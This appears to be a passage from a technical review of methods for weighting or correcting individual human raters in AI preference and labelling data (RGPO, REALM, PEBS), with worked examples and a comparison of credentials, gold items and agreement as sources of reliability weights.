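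It isn't clear how much of RGPO's gain comes from giving better raters more weight. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it also removed many disputed examples. When Huang and colleagues removed comparisons on which raters had reported low confidence, the gain in the Llama DPO test was only 0.5 points, compared with 2.7 for RGPO. A closer test would remove the same number of comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

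Reliability scores need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues found that very low scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled only a few comparisons. The score also averages a rater's accuracy on the three labels, so a rater who never chooses "tie" can't score above 0.67, even with perfect judgement on every other comparison. The average score in MultiPref was 0.646.

They also reported gains of up to 11.7 points on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for a person. Although real people gave the labels, these gains therefore don't show that weighting individual raters works.

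#### Learning reliability during training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while the model is learning the task. They assume that rater i gives label y with probability

βᵢ × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where K is the number of possible labels. A rater with β = 1 follows the model's predictions, and one with β = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and every β together. Because the model's predictions provide a point of comparison, the method works even if each item has only one label, whereas Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs several.

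For the tests with real labels, Ghiasvand and colleagues used four datasets and kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the official answers. On the Wikipedia tasks, for example, they kept 150 of each. The table shows the accuracy of a mid-sized model when it had several labels per item:

| Task | All labels, ignoring who gave them | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
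| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Opinions in film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

Across two model sizes and the first three tasks, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 1.6 points when each item had several labels and 4.2 points when each had one. These gains are probably larger than a developer would get from an ordinary pool of raters, because the researchers removed the middling raters. On the fourth task, where trained raters were about equally good, no method had a clear advantage. A developer who has already hired people of similar skill may therefore gain nothing from weighting them.

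Simulated raters produced larger gains. REALM beat training on the unweighted labels in 152 of 162 tests, by 5.0 points on average. The largest gains came with a pool of one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a question with two options, the weaker two nearly always pick the wrong answer, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". In one test with this pool, REALM raised accuracy from 26% to 76%. Without the dataset used in that test, the largest model's average gain with this pool falls from 17.3 points to 9.0.

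Dawid and Skene's algorithm can fail badly when most raters are poor. When all three simulated raters in the same pool labelled every item in a four-option science quiz, a model trained on the algorithm's labels was right only 19.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 43.0% with majority-vote labels and 56.6% with REALM. REALM probably did better because the model had already learned something about the subject. If a model had learned the same misconceptions as the ordinary raters, REALM could instead give the specialist's labels less weight.

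#### Correcting for harsh and generous raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for how each person uses a rating scale instead of giving some people less weight. The method takes the scores from an existing reward model and fits a straight line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward score + offset

A harsh rater has a low offset, and someone who uses only the middle of the scale has a small slope. With only a few ratings, a personal line is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The share that comes from the rater's own estimate is

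ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly differ and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose that the average offset is 50, one rater's own estimate is 70, τ² is 100 and a single rating has a noise variance of 400. After four ratings, V is 400/4 = 100, so ω is 0.5 and the adjusted offset is 60. After 36 ratings, it is 68.

Raj tested PEBS on real ratings. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting 1,394 people's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. On the *PluriHarms* ratings of harmful prompts, it reduced the error by 9.7%. The offsets alone reduced the PRISM error by 7.5%, so PRISM raters differed mainly in how generously they scored.

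These corrections barely change the reward model's rankings. Raising or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change which answer scores higher, and the share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. PEBS may still help indirectly. When Raj relabelled comparisons using the corrected scores and trained two new models on them, accuracy on comparisons from unseen people rose by 8.8 and 12.9 points.

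The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than no personal correction. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters, mostly because it pulled unusual raters towards the average. On MultiPref, whose labels record preferences rather than ratings on a continuous scale, the improvement was only 0.5%.

### Credentials, gold items or agreement

A developer can take reliability weights from three sources:

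| Source of the weights | What the developer needs | How the weights fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A CV, plus evidence that the credential predicts accuracy on this task | Individuals with the same credential can differ widely, or the credential may not matter for the task |
| Gold items | Known answers, including enough rare and misleading items | Scores from short tests depend heavily on luck, and gold items may be easier than the real work |
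| Agreement | Usually at least three raters on the same items, with mostly independent errors | Raters who share a mistake gain weight and those who avoid it lose weight |

Credentials are easy to check, but a developer can't work out from them alone how much weight to give a rater. In the German study of wound photographs, the gap in accuracy between qualified and other staff would justify about 1.7 votes for each qualified person under the log-odds rule, if errors are independent. The developer can calculate this only because researchers tested both groups on the photographs. Giving experienced raters a double vote without such evidence made the solar-panel outlines less precise.

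The most extreme form of credential weighting treats one senior person as always right. Walter and Irwig warn that this biases everyone else's estimated error rates. If that person is actually 90% accurate, an equally accurate colleague with independent errors would appear 82% accurate, and a 75% accurate rater would appear 70% accurate.

Gold items measure task skill directly, but small samples produce erratic weights. A rater who gets 45 of 50 items right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about eight points, so the right weight could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.7 times that of a 75% rater. A rater with a perfect score would get an infinite weight. The developer can avoid this by pulling scores towards the average, as PEBS does. For example, adding three imaginary right answers and one wrong one to every rater's results would turn 50 out of 50 into 53 out of 54.

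When raters compare answers by preference, gold items can test only the parts of the judgement that have a correct answer. If a rater spots every wrong drug dose, that is a reason to give more weight to their ratings of safety, but not to their ratings of how kind an answer sounds.

Estimating reliability from agreement requires no extra labelling if raters have already labelled the same items, and it uses all of their labels instead of a short test. A developer who has some gold items can combine the two methods. Whitehill and colleagues' model accepts known answers for some items, which can improve its estimates of everyone's skill and of the other items' labels. The developer can also use gold items to check the agreement estimates. If a specialist scores well on them but agrees poorly with the other raters, the developer should examine the disputed items before reducing the specialist's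 weight.
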